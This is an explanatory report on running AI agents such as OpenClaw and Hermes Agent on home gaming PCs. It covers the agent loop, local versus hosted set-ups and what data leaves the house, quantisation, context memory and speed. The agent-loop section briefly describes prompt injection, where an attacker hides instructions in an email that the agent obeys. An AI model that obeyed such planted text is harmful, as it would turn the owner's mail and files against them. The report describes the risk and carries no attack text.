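# Personal AI agents on home gaming PCs: what they can run, what they can do, and what changes for safety

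## What is a locally run AI agent?

A locally run AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person, using a language model on that person's computer to choose each step. It can search a mailbox, read and edit files, browse the web, and write and run code. Most people use language models through chatbots, whose models run in a company's datacenter. Since 2023, free software has let hobbyists run smaller models at home, and since late 2025, other free programs have turned those models into agents. A PC with a good gaming graphics card can now run such an agent.

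### Models, weights and tokens

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for calculating with them. During training, the developer uses a vast amount of text to adjust the weights until the model is good at predicting what comes next. A model's size is its number of weights. Qwen3.6 27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 27 billion.

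The model handles text as tokens, pieces that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Writing a 200-word email therefore takes well over 200 rounds of calculation.

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, whether or not the training data and code are public. A hosted model runs in a datacenter, and customers send it text over the internet and receive text back. The host sees each request and can refuse it, log it, close the customer's account, or change or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model has none of these powers over a copy on somebody's PC.

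The two categories overlap, because any company with enough hardware can host an open-weight model. Some open-weight models are also too large to run at home. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family includes a 9B model that suits a mid-range gaming card and a 397B model that is far too large for any gaming card. The most capable models at a given date, usually called frontier models, are nearly all hosted.

### The agent loop

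A model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a program around it, called the harness. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, an explainer on OpenAI's coding agent, says the model does the reasoning at each step, while the harness runs commands, collects their output, manages permissions and decides when the work is over. The two communicate through tool calls, which are short pieces of structured text that name a tool, such as "search mail", and give its inputs. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes this loop of model output and tool use as common to all AI agents.

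A small business owner might type, "Find the latest invoice from the printing firm, check it against my orders spreadsheet, and draft a reply." The harness first assembles a prompt, the text that goes to the model. The prompt contains the harness's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, and the owner's request. The loop might then go as follows.

| Model call | What the model produces | What the harness does |
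|---|---|---|
| 1 | A tool call to search the mailbox for the firm's name and "invoice" | Runs the search and adds a list of three emails to the prompt |
| 2 | A tool call to open the newest email and its attachment | Extracts the text of both and adds it |
| 3 | A tool call to read the orders sheet | Opens the spreadsheet and adds the relevant rows |
| 4 | A tool call to save a draft reply: the invoice charges for 14 boxes, the order was for 12 | Writes the draft to the mailbox and adds a confirmation |
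| 5 | A message telling the owner about the discrepancy and the draft | Shows the message and ends the loop |

The model keeps no record between calls, so the harness supplies one each time. In this example, the harness adds the invoice text to the prompt after the second call and sends it to the model in calls 3, 4 and 5. It sends the text again if the owner asks a follow-up question, because each new message is sent with the earlier messages and tool calls, as OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains. The prompt keeps growing until it approaches the limit of the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once. For agent work with OpenClaw, a harness described below, NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* suggests a window of 65,536 tokens.

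Call 4 differs from the earlier calls because it changes something outside the conversation by creating a draft email. OpenAI makes the same point about its coding agent, whose main output is often the code it edits on the user's machine, while its closing message hands control back to the user. If the owner had let the harness send mail without asking, call 4 could have sent the email instead of drafting it. The prompt also mixes the owner's instructions with text that strangers wrote, such as the body of the email. This makes prompt injection possible, where an attacker hides instructions in a message and the agent obeys them.

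The loop can also break when a model produces text that resembles a tool call but lacks the required structure. OpenClaw then leaves it as text and logs a warning, and no tool runs. OpenClaw's *Local models* cautions that a model that loads properly and answers a short prompt may still fail in a full agent task. The invoice task, for example, requires four correct tool calls in a row.

### Harnesses and model runners

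Two harnesses dominate discussion of personal agents. One is OpenClaw, by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, who built the prototype in an hour, according to Roytburg's *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* (2026). He released it in November 2025, and it was called Clawdbot and then Moltbot before becoming OpenClaw in January 2026. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, describes it as an agent that people install on their own machine and talk to through WhatsApp or Discord. It can manage files, check email, adjust a calendar, and shop and make bookings on the web. By mid-February 2026, the project had 600 contributors and 196,000 stars (bookmarks by users) on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Willison (2026).

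Hermes Agent followed in February 2026 from Nous Research, a New York laboratory that also trains open-weight models. It has much the same access to files, messaging apps and the web. According to Nous Research's *Hermes Agent*, it differs in that it saves methods that worked as reusable "skills" and keeps a memory across sessions. DeepLearning.AI's *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw* reports that Hermes overtook OpenClaw in daily tokens on a leaderboard run by OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many hosted models. The ranking is a poor guide to home use because tokens generated on a user's own PC don't pass through OpenRouter.

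A harness needs something to run the model, and on a home PC that is a model runner. Three names recur:

- llama.cpp is an open-source library that the programmer Georgi Gerganov began in March 2023 to run Meta's Llama models on ordinary computers. Much of the other software for running models at home builds on it.
- Ollama, by Jeffrey Morgan and Michael Chiang, dates from July 2023. It downloads a model by name and runs it with a single command, using llama.cpp underneath.
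- LM Studio, a desktop application with a graphical interface, appeared in May 2023. It too uses llama.cpp, can work entirely offline and can serve a model to other programs, as NVIDIA notes.

All three can present a model to the harness in the same format that OpenAI uses for its hosted models. The harness sends its prompt to an address and receives text back, and this works in much the same way whether the address belongs to a datacenter or to the PC itself. In OpenClaw, a few lines in a settings file determine which is used. The programs' roles also overlap. OpenClaw can install and manage a llama.cpp server, and Hermes Agent has included one since version 0.22.0, according to a user's guide by Crosley. Ollama now also sells access to hosted models. The name of the program on the screen is therefore weak evidence of where the model runs.

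### Three arrangements that all pass for "local"

People apply the word "local" to at least three different set-ups, and the invoice task shows how much depends on which one they mean.

An agent is fully local only when **the harness and the model both run at home**. Tom's Guide's *Ditch the data center* is a first-hand account of using Hermes Agent with a 27B Qwen model on a laptop to work through the writer's email and calendar. In this arrangement, all five model calls in the invoice task would stay inside the machine. NVIDIA promises in its OpenClaw instructions that no data leaves unless the owner adds cloud or external integrations, but that exception is broad. A mailbox usually sits on a provider's server, so the provider handles the search and stores the draft, as it would with any mail program. A search engine receives the agent's web queries, and WhatsApp carries any instructions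 the owner sends through it. But an AI company no longer receives the whole working record of the task.

**Harness at home, hosted model.** The program runs on the owner's PC and has access to the owner's files, but each model call goes to a datacenter. Most personal agents run this way, according to *Personal AI, On Personal Devices* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2026). The paper gives this claim as background, not as a survey result. Its researchers, from Stanford University and the computing company Lambda, built OpenJarvis, a system meant to run the model at home as well. A freeCodeCamp tutorial, *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*, is consistent with the claim. Its prerequisites include a key for Anthropic's hosted models, a WhatsApp account and a machine that stays on.

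In this arrangement, the files stay on the disk, but the agent sends their contents to the host as soon as it opens them. The host receives the list of emails, the text of the invoice, the spreadsheet rows and the draft reply, most of it several times. Files that the agent never opens stay private, but an owner who hears that the agent "runs on your machine" could easily expect all the files to stay private.

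**A hybrid.** Some set-ups keep routine steps at home and send others to a hosted model. How much leaves the house depends on the rule for sending, and the rules in use differ a good deal:

- OpenClaw lets the owner name a first-choice model and fallbacks. With a local model first and a hosted one behind it, the prompt goes out when the local model returns an error, however sensitive the material.
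- Another option in OpenClaw, a runner called llmman, can keep small prompts at home and send only oversized ones out. Because an agent's prompt grows with every step, the oversized ones will often be those with the most private material in them.
- Perplexity's Portable Computer starts every task on the owner's machine and asks permission before it sends a difficult step to the cloud, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia says 'local AI is here'*.
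- Bionic, a separate agent app that LM Studio (2026) launched in July, leaves the switch to the user. The company promises to retain nothing from requests to its hosted models, a promise that a customer cannot verify from home.

Unless the harness trims the prompt first, an owner who lets the agent send one step to a hosted model is letting it send most of the record, because a step in the agent loop rarely makes sense without the steps before it. If the owner approved sending only call 4, which drafts the reply, the hosted model would still need the invoice and the order to write anything useful.

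OpenJarvis also combines hosted and home models, but it uses the hosted ones only for tuning. Hosted frontier models analyze records of the agent's earlier runs and propose changes to its set-up, and the agent then runs on the home model alone. Data can therefore leave the house during tuning, even though none goes to a hosted model during use.

Hermes Agent can also run on a server rented for a few dollars a month. The owner controls such an agent, but its harness and model can both run outside the owner's home.

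### What counts as gaming hardware

A home gaming PC here means a PC with one gaming graphics card. The card has its own fast memory, called VRAM, separate from the PC's system memory, and the amount of VRAM largely determines which models run well. NVIDIA, which bases most of its recommendations on memory size, suggests a 9B or 12B model for its gaming cards with 12 to 16 gigabytes and Qwen3.6 27B for cards with 24 gigabytes or more. NVIDIA sells the cards, so its recommendations deserve some caution.

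The nearest alternative is a machine with unified memory, which the processor and graphics unit share and which is usually larger but slower than a gaming card's memory. Apple's recent computers work this way, and so does Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop machine with 128 gigabytes that Tom's Guide priced at $4,699. It runs Linux, and Nvidia first aimed it at developers. Laptops with related chips, under the name RTX Spark, run Windows and also play games, so the two kinds of machine overlap. Professional workstations and rigs with several graphics cards fall outside the category.

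Advice on how much hardware an agent needs has changed considerably. An earlier edition of OpenClaw's guide to local models recommended two fully equipped Mac Studios or a comparable set of graphics cards, costing $30,000 or more, to run an agent comfortably. The newer edition describes a setup that chooses a model to suit the user's machine, starting from 8 gigabytes of system memory, though the developers add that meeting this minimum doesn't guarantee that a model will fit or run quickly.

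A minimum requirement on a setup page leaves three questions open. The first is whether an agent runs on such a PC at a speed and cost that people will accept. The second is what it can do there compared with an agent that uses a hosted model. The third is who can watch it or stop it when the model comes without a hosting company's safety filters and only the owner sees what it is asked to do.

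## Which models fit in a gaming PC's memory?

For an agent to run at a good speed, the graphics card's memory should hold the whole model and the text it is working on. A runner can push the excess into system memory, but the model then writes much more slowly, as Engadget's *What hardware does your PC need to run a local AI model?* explains. The requirement is a simple sum:

memory needed = weights + KV cache + overhead

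The weights take up the most memory. Their size in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per weight, divided by 8. Developers usually publish weights in BF16, a number format that uses 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, the successor to Qwen3.6 27B, therefore needs about 54 GB in its published form, but the largest gaming cards have 32 GB.

Quantisation, or storing each weight with fewer bits, makes the model small enough for a gaming PC. The popular format Q4_K_M typically averages 4.85 bits per weight, so the weights take up 27 billion × 4.85 ÷ 8 bytes, or about 16.4 GB. Actual files can be somewhat larger. In bartowski's *Qwen3.8 27B GGUF*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the Q4_K_M file is 17.77 GB, or about 5.2 bits per weight. The format keeps some parts of the model at higher precision, and the file includes extra layers that help the model generate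 text faster.

The calculations below allow 2 GB for overhead, which covers the runner's working space and the memory Windows and other programs use to draw the screen. bartowski advises choosing a file 1 to 2 GB smaller than the card's memory, which leaves enough room to load a model and hold a short conversation. An agent needs more room because the KV cache, the working memory for text the model has already read, can grow to several gigabytes.

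### How quantisation works

Four bits can represent only 16 values. Weights may be much larger in one part of a model than in another, so a single set of 16 values would suit most of the model badly. *Llamas on the Web* (2026) describes how the tools in llama.cpp instead divide the weights into small blocks and choose a scale for each block based on the range of its weights.

In Q4_0, the simplest 4-bit format, a block has 32 weights. The tool stores each weight as a whole number from −8 to 7, and the runner multiplies that number by the block's scale to get an approximate weight back. If the scale is 0.02, a weight of 0.053 is 2.65 steps from zero, so the tool stores a 3, and the runner reads it as 0.06. The scale takes up 16 bits, or half a bit for each of the 32 weights, so this 4-bit format uses 4.5 bits per weight.

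The rounding error depends on the step, which is the distance between neighbouring values that a weight can be rounded to. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives the standard approximation of the step as 2a ÷ (2ᵇ − 1), where b is the number of bits and the weights in a block lie between −a and a. Going from 8 bits to 4 multiplies the step by 17, and going from 4 to 2 multiplies it by a further 5. Smaller blocks help because one unusually large weight then enlarges the step for fewer other weights.

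Q4_K_M refines the method by grouping weights into super-blocks of 256 and dividing these into smaller groups. Each smaller group has its own scale and an offset, which means the 16 levels don't have to centre on zero. The tool also compresses the scales and offsets. The "M" stands for medium, a compromise between file size and accuracy. Volunteers developed these formats through code contributions and informal tests, and *Llamas on the Web* notes that they never explained the reasons for the design.

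Whoever makes the file can also influence which weights the errors affect most. bartowski first runs sample text through the model to estimate which weights matter most to its output, and the tool then prioritizes reducing errors in those weights. Nearly two-thirds of the sample for Qwen3.8-27B is tool-calling and reasoning conversations, which resemble an agent's work more closely than ordinary prose does.

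NVFP4 is NVIDIA's alternative for its newer cards. It uses 4-bit floating-point numbers, whose levels lie closer together near zero, where most weights are. Each small block of weights shares an 8-bit scale, and the whole table of weights shares a further 32-bit scale. The RTX 50 series can calculate with these numbers directly. NVFP4 uses fewer bits for both the weights and the model's intermediate results, while llama.cpp's formats do so only for the stored weights. NVIDIA's *Develop Local AI Apps* recommends Q4_K_M for llama.cpp and NVFP4 for vLLM, a runner that businesses often use on servers.

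### What fewer bits cost in quality

Storing a model's weights at 4 bits reduces its quality only slightly on short tests. *Qwen3.8 27B MagicQuant GGUF*, on Hugging Face, reports its uploader's comparison of a 15.7 GB mixed 4-bit file with the BF16 original. The 4-bit file's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, was only 0.25% higher. This suggests that the 4-bit model handles ordinary text about as well as the original, but it doesn't show that an agent will choose the right tool.

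*Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026) tested NVFP4 on questions with known answers. Qwen3-8B lost about 2 percentage points on tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and common sense. Google's Gemma3-12B lost about 4 points on knowledge and mathematics. With a 4-bit format that left the intermediate results at 16 bits, Gemma lost less than half a point on mathematics, so the speed of NVFP4 can come with a loss of accuracy.

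Quantised models tend to lose more performance as inputs get longer, which matters for an agent that accumulates text as it works. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) found this in five models, using tasks that included finding facts hidden in texts of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. Across all tasks, the 8-bit versions lost less than 1% on average, and the three 4-bit methods lost 1.8%, 2.7% and 6.9%. But with one 4-bit method, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59% on a retrieval test on which Qwen2.5 72B lost nothing. The models date from 2024, however, and the tests did not include llama.cpp's formats.

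The most informative agent test suggests that compressing a model to 4 bits can cause more errors without much change in the final score. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had agents try to solve simulated customers' problems by calling tools. With Google's Gemma 4 31B, the success rate in the telecom tasks barely changed, from 66.7% at 16 bits to 65.4% at 4 bits. But the share of tool calls that named a tool the agent didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. Nearly all of these calls named real tools that only the customer could use, and the 16-bit model made the same mistakes less often.

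The score held up because the test allowed ten failed calls per task, so the agent could usually try again. When Jang and colleagues recalculated the scores with only two failures allowed, the 4-bit version fell 16.7 points behind. A home agent often gets no second try. It can repeat a failed search in a few seconds, but it may not be able to undo a mistaken deletion or recall a misaddressed email.

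Not all models suffered this damage. Qwen3.6-27B called a wrong tool in 0.38% of cases at 16 bits and 0.47% at 4 bits, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At 8 bits, no model's final score fell significantly. Jang and colleagues concluded that quantisation mostly multiplies errors a model already makes, so a model that makes almost none is little affected. They also found a simple remedy. When a call failed, the harness reminded the agent which tools it had, and the 4-bit Gemma's success rate rose to 71.3%.

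Other agent tests give a mixed picture:

- Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found no statistically significant loss when they gave 4-bit coding agents competition problems. Behaviour did change. A 7B model had solved 17 problems without running its code and 10 after running it; in one 4-bit version, those numbers became 0 and 25. All the agents scored low, which makes small losses hard to detect.
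- Dong and colleagues (2025) found that 4 bits cost 1% to 3% on planning and tool use but 10% to 15% on realistic applications, according to *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026).
- *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026) compared 8-bit and 4-bit versions of two models after a tool had failed. Neither version recovered more reliably. For one model, the difference ranged from 50 points in favour of 4 bits to 35 points in favour of 8 bits, depending on the wording of the prompt.

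Losses are clearer below 4 bits. When Kurt tested Llama 3.1 8B in three 3-bit formats, the model's average score over five tests fell from 69.5 to between 65.5 and 68.8. In the smallest of those formats, its mathematics score fell from 77.6 to 68.3, while its score on a common-sense test hardly changed. Agent work is more like the mathematics test because it involves chains of steps that depend on one another.

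Small agents stop working at 2 bits. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (Prejzner, 2026) tested three models of 7B to 11B on 67 tool-use tasks with instructions mostly in Polish. The best model completed 72% of the tasks at 3 bits but 4.5% at 2 bits, where it often made up an answer instead of calling a tool. The other two models' scores also collapsed at 2 bits. Larger models tend to tolerate compression better, and bartowski describes some 2-bit files of Qwen3.8-27B as "surprisingly usable", but that description doesn't show that they work as agents.

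A model loses almost no quality at 8 bits, if it fits in memory at that size. 4 bits is a reasonable default for a model that already handles tools well, but a larger model compressed to 2 bits is a poor choice for an agent. The evidence for 4 bits is somewhat indirect, because most of the agent tests used formats common on servers rather than Q4_K_M.

### What the context window costs

A model writes each new token by comparing it with earlier ones, a step called attention. For this it needs two lists of numbers for every earlier token, a key and a value. The runner keeps them in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to calculate them again each time. The cache therefore grows with every token, by an amount that depends on the model's design:

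bytes per token = 2 × layers with full attention × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per value

The 2 stands for the key and the value, each of which is a list of numbers. A layer is one stage of the model's calculation, a KV head is one set of keys and values within a layer, and the head dimension is the length of each list.

According to the model card from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, Qwen3.8-27B has 64 layers in 16 groups of four. In each group, one layer uses full attention and needs keys and values for all earlier tokens. The other three use Gated DeltaNet, which saves memory by condensing the earlier text into a fixed-size summary. Those 48 summaries take roughly 150 MB in total, regardless of the text's length. Only the 16 full-attention layers keep a cache that grows with the text, and each has 4 KV heads of dimension 256. Storing both keys and values at 2 bytes per value takes 2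 × 16 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 65,536 bytes, or 64 KiB, per token.

| Tokens in context | Cache with 16 full-attention layers | Cache if all 64 layers kept one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 KiB | 256 KiB |
| 32,768 | 2 GiB | 8 GiB |
| 65,536 | 4 GiB | 16 GiB |
| 262,144 (the model's standard maximum) | 16 GiB | 64 GiB |

If every layer had a growing cache, the model would need 16 GiB of cache for the 65,536-token window that NVIDIA suggests for OpenClaw, about as much memory as its 4-bit weights take up. The mixed design cuts the cache to 4 GiB. The cache is also smaller because the 24 query heads in each full-attention layer share 4 sets of keys and values. If each head had its own set, the cache would be six times as large.

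Older models can use more cache memory per token, even when they are small. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, all with full attention, and 8 KV heads of dimension 128. Its cache takes 128 KiB per token, twice as much as the cache of a model more than three times its size.

The runner can also quantise the cache, storing each value in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the memory the cache needs. Knoop and Holtmann used this to run contexts of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens on 16 GB cards. They cite earlier work in which an 8-bit cache preserved over 99% of accuracy on standard tests. Those tests use short texts, though, and Jang and colleagues kept the cache at 16 bits in their agent experiments, so the effect of an 8-bit cache on long agent tasks is uncertain.

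### Why agents need so much context

An agent usually needs more cache than a chat because its prompt also holds tool descriptions and whatever the tools return, which can include whole web pages. A chat of ten exchanges, each with a 50-token question and a 300-token answer, comes to 3,500 tokens, which take up about 0.2 GiB of cache in Qwen3.8-27B. If an agent's instructions and tool descriptions take 10,000 tokens and each of ten steps adds 3,000 tokens of results and 500 of reasoning, the total is 45,000 tokens and the cache needs about 2.7 GiB.

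Reasoning can take up much of the context. Qwen3.8-27B writes out its thinking before it acts, and by default it keeps the thinking from all earlier steps. Qwen recommends this for agents because it keeps their decisions consistent and avoids repeated reasoning. Users can turn off this retention to free up context.

Errors can also increase memory use. In the telecom tasks that Jang and colleagues ran, the 4-bit Gemma made 9.4 tool calls per task, compared with 7.3 for the 16-bit version, and each extra call added text to the prompt. A longer prompt needs a larger cache, which can take up part of the memory that quantisation saves on weights.

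Developers test their models with large context windows. Qwen ran several of its coding evaluations with a 256K-token window, which takes 16 GiB of cache at the usual 2 bytes per value. An owner with a smaller card can run the same model but can't match those test conditions, at least on tasks long enough to fill the window.

### What fits on each card

The table below shows how many tokens fit in each card's memory after subtracting the weights and 2 GiB of overhead, with the cache at 2 bytes per value. All sizes are in GiB because a "24 GB" card holds 24 GiB, or 25.8 GB, while download pages list file sizes in decimal gigabytes. The 17.77 GB file for Qwen3.8-27B therefore takes up 16.5 GiB.

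| Card | Model and format | Weights | Left for cache | Context, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | Qwen3-4B, 8-bit | 4.0 GiB | 2.0 GiB | about 15,000 |
| 8 GB | Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit | 4.6 GiB | 1.4 GiB | about 12,000 |
| 12 GB | Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit | 4.6 GiB | 5.4 GiB | about 45,000 |
| 12 GB | Qwen3.5 9B, 4-bit | 5.4 GiB | 4.6 GiB | 75,000 or more |
| 16 GB | Qwen3.5 9B, 4-bit | 5.4 GiB | 8.6 GiB | 140,000 or more |
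| 16 GB | Qwen3.8-27B, 3-bit (IQ3_M) | 12.9 GiB | 1.1 GiB | about 17,000 |
| 24 GB | Qwen3.8-27B, 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 16.5 GiB | 5.5 GiB | about 89,000 |
| 24 GB | Qwen3.8-27B, 5-bit (Q5_K_M) | 19.3 GiB | 2.7 GiB | about 44,000 |
| 32 GB | Qwen3.8-27B, 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 16.5 GiB | 13.5 GiB | about 220,000 |
| 32 GB | Qwen3.8-27B, 6-bit (Q6_K) | 21.8 GiB | 8.2 GiB | about 134,000 |
| 32 GB | Qwen3.8-27B, 8-bit (Q8_0) | 27.1 GiB | 2.9 GiB | about 47,000 |

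The sizes for Qwen3.8-27B are those of bartowski's files. Engadget gives the size of Llama 3.1 8B in Ollama's library, and the size for Qwen3-4B is that of *Qwen3-4B-Q8_0.gguf* on Hugging Face. The rows for Qwen3.5 9B are estimates that assume 5.2 bits per weight and a cache that uses no more memory per token than that of Qwen3.8-27B, which has the same basic architecture and three times as many parameters.

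An 8 GB card can run a small model, but a few long web pages would fill its context. A 12 GB card can give an agent a workable context window if the model's cache uses little memory per token. The 4-bit file of Qwen3.8-27B is slightly too large for a 16 GB card, and the 3-bit file leaves room for only 17,000 tokens, so a 9B model with a long context is likely to be the better agent on that card. A 24 GB card is the smallest that holds the 27B model at 4 bits with the 65,536 tokens of context suggested for OpenClaw.

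The owner of a 32 GB card can choose between precision and context. The 8-bit file avoids nearly all the loss from quantisation but leaves room for only 47,000 tokens of context. With the 4-bit file and a 1-byte cache, the full 262,144 tokens fit, because the cache then needs 8 GiB. Another model for these cards is Meta's Muse Glimmer, which has 30B parameters and a context of over 120,000 tokens. NVIDIA advertises it for the 32 GB RTX 5090.

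Some uses reduce these figures. An agent that looks at screenshots needs Qwen3.8-27B's image-processing component, a separate 0.9 GB file, and loading it reduces the available context by about 14,000 tokens. A game running at the same time could take several gigabytes. Agents that work in parallel each need their own cache. This is one reason Knoop and Holtmann, who required each set-up to handle four requests at once, report shorter limits.

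### Models that store more than they use

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model uses only a small share of its weights for each token. Many of its layers contain a large number of separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, has 21 billion parameters and uses 3.6 billion per token. This reduces the computation and time per token but not the storage needed, because the next token may need different experts and the runner has to keep all of them ready.

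According to Engadget, gpt-oss-20b takes 14 GB in Ollama's library. OpenAI released it in MXFP4, a 4-bit format similar to Nvidia's NVFP4 that also works on other makers' hardware. On a 16 GB card, the model leaves about 1 GiB for the cache. If only its active weights had to be in memory, it would need little more than 2 GB.

The same applies to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which Jang and colleagues tested. The "A3B" in its name means that 3 billion parameters are active, but all 35 billion take up memory, about 21 GB at 4.85 bits per parameter. It needs more memory than Qwen3.8-27B but does roughly a ninth of the calculation per token. People with plenty of system memory can keep some of the experts there, but the model then runs more slowly.

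The largest open-weight models are also MoE models, and they are far too large for any gaming card. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, has 1 trillion parameters. Engadget cites an estimate from Unsloth, which publishes compressed versions of open models, that K2.6 needs about 600 GB at 4 bits. That would fill 18 cards with 32 GB each. Its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights take up about 1.4 TB. They would fill 41 such cards, without counting the memory needed for context.

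Heavier quantisation can't make Kimi K2.6 fit on a 24 GB card. The format would have to store each weight in about 0.2 bits, and the smallest file that bartowski offers for Qwen3.8-27B still uses about 2.7 bits per weight. Even Llama 3.3 70B, at 43 GB in 4-bit form, is too large for a 32 GB card. With 2 GiB of overhead and 4 GiB for the cache, a 24 GB card can hold a 4-bit model of at most roughly 30 billion parameters, and a 32 GB card can hold one of roughly 43 billion.

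## How fast does a local agent work, and what does it cost to run?

An agent's speed depends on how fast its language model reads text and how fast it writes, and reading is much faster. In a test that a user posted on Hugging Face in March 2025, an 8B model at 8 bits read 12,207 tokens per second on an RTX 5090 and wrote 143.

When the model reads a prompt, all the tokens are available from the start, so the card can fetch a block of weights from memory once and apply it to hundreds of tokens. The card's arithmetic speed therefore limits how fast the model reads. When the model writes, it produces one token at a time, and the card has to fetch all the weights in use again for each token, so it spends most of its time waiting for memory. am17an's *Optimizing Token Generation in llama.cpp's CUDA Backend* calls reading compute-bound and writing memory-bound. A model needs roughly two operations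 per weight for each token, so the 8B model did about 196 trillion operations a second while reading and 2.3 trillion while writing.

### The ceiling on writing speed

Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes that memory can deliver per second, gives an upper limit on writing speed:

maximum tokens per second = bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

The RTX 5090 has a memory bandwidth of up to 1.8 TB/s, according to Knoop and Holtmann. A dense model reads all its weights for every token, so one with 16.4 GB of weights can write at most 1,800 ÷ 16.4 = 110 tokens per second. Ordinary system memory is about 20 times slower. A pair of DDR5-5600 modules delivers about 90 GB/s, which limits the same model to 5.5 tokens per second. Engadget puts normal reading pace at 5 to 10 tokens per second, so this would be barely fast enough for a chat. An agent's owner also has to wait while it writes a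 lot of text that nobody reads.

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model with 3 billion active parameters reads only about 1.8 GB of weights per token at 4.85 bits per weight. It can generate at most about 990 tokens per second on the RTX 5090, or about 49 when its weights are in system memory.

The table compares these ceilings with measured speeds. The 8B result comes from Hugging Face and the MoE result from am17an. Hessling averaged 19 runs of a 27B model on agent and programming tasks. ai-suka's *DFlash on RTX 3090* (2026) covers an older 24 GB card. Engadget quotes Ollama's test of the DGX Spark, Nvidia's small desktop machine with unified memory.

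| Machine | Model | Weights read per token | Ceiling, tokens/s | Measured, tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | Llama 8B, 8-bit | 8.5 GB | 211 | 143 |
| RTX 5090 | Qwen3.6-27B, 5-bit | 19 GB | 95 | 55 |
| RTX 3090 | Qwen3.5-27B, 4-bit | 16 GB | 59 | 38 |
| DGX Spark | Llama 70B, 4-bit | 43 GB | 6.3 | 4.4 |
| RTX 5090 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 4-bit | 1.8 GB | 990 | 352 |

The dense models reached 58% to 70% of their ceilings, but the MoE model reached only 36%. Fetching the MoE model's weights takes about 1 millisecond per token, but at 352 tokens per second each token took 2.8 milliseconds. Small delays account for the rest. They hardly matter for a dense model whose weights take 10 milliseconds to fetch. am17an's post describes ways to reduce these delays, such as merging small calculations into larger ones.

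Writing also slows down as the context fills, because the card has to read the KV cache as well as the weights for each token. With 65,536 tokens in context, the cache of Qwen3.8-27B adds 4.3 GB to each read, and the maximum speed on the RTX 5090 falls from 110 to 87 tokens per second.

A poor set-up can reduce speed by far more than that. Zenn's *Verifying Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on RTX 5090* (2026) reports an initial speed of 18 tokens per second on a machine that had run the model's predecessor at 214. An owner who sees a very low figure should check the software settings before concluding that the card is at fault.

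### How long one task takes

Suppose an agent needs 40 turns for a task and reads 2,000 new tokens and writes 800 in each turn. In total, it reads 80,000 new tokens and writes 32,000.

The chip maker AMD has published speeds for two of its own products running OpenClaw with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. According to AMD, the Ryzen AI Max+, a processor with 128 GB of unified memory, generates about 45 tokens per second and processes 10,000 input tokens in 19.5 seconds. Wccftech's *AMD Ryzen AI MAX APUs & Radeon AI PRO GPUs Offer Stunning Capabilities In OpenClaw AI Agent* reports that the Radeon AI PRO R9700, a workstation card with 32 GB of memory, generates 120 tokens per second and processes 10,000 input tokens in 4.4 seconds.

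| | Reading 80,000 tokens | Writing 32,000 tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radeon AI PRO R9700 | 35 s | 267 s | about 300 s |
| Ryzen AI Max+ | 156 s | 711 s | about 870 s |

The task takes 5 minutes on the card and over 14 on the other machine, not counting the time the tools need. Most of the task time on both is spent writing. An RTX 5090 gaming card would cut the writing to 150 seconds at the 214 tokens per second that Zenn reports for this model. A dense 27B model at Hessling's 55 tokens per second would need nearly 10 minutes for the writing alone.

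These totals assume that the runner keeps the cache between turns and processes only the new text. If it discards the cache, the model has to process the whole conversation again every turn. The prompt in turn n has 2,800n − 800 tokens, which adds up to 2,264,000 tokens over 40 turns, 28 times as many as with the cache. The task would then take about 21 minutes on the R9700 and 85 minutes on the Ryzen machine. These times are optimistic, because processing slows down as prompts get longer.

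A runner can reuse its cache only up to the first point where the new prompt differs from the old one. If a harness puts the current time at the top of the prompt, or trims old messages to save space, the model has to reprocess everything after the change. Another agent can also push the cache out of memory.

Real agents may depend on the cache even more than in this example. *Still 141 tok/s Per Stream at 8-Way Concurrency* describes one day on a home server with two RTX 5090s (2026) running Qwen3.8-27B. The server handled about 224 million prompt tokens, 182 million of them from the cache, and generated 2.25 million tokens. That is about 100 prompt tokens for each token generated, compared with 71 in the example.

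### Running models that are too large for the card

A dense model loses most of its speed when part of it spills into system memory. With a quarter of a 16.4 GB model in system memory, each token takes 7 milliseconds for the part on the RTX 5090 and 46 milliseconds for the part in system memory. This lowers the maximum speed from 110 tokens per second to 19.

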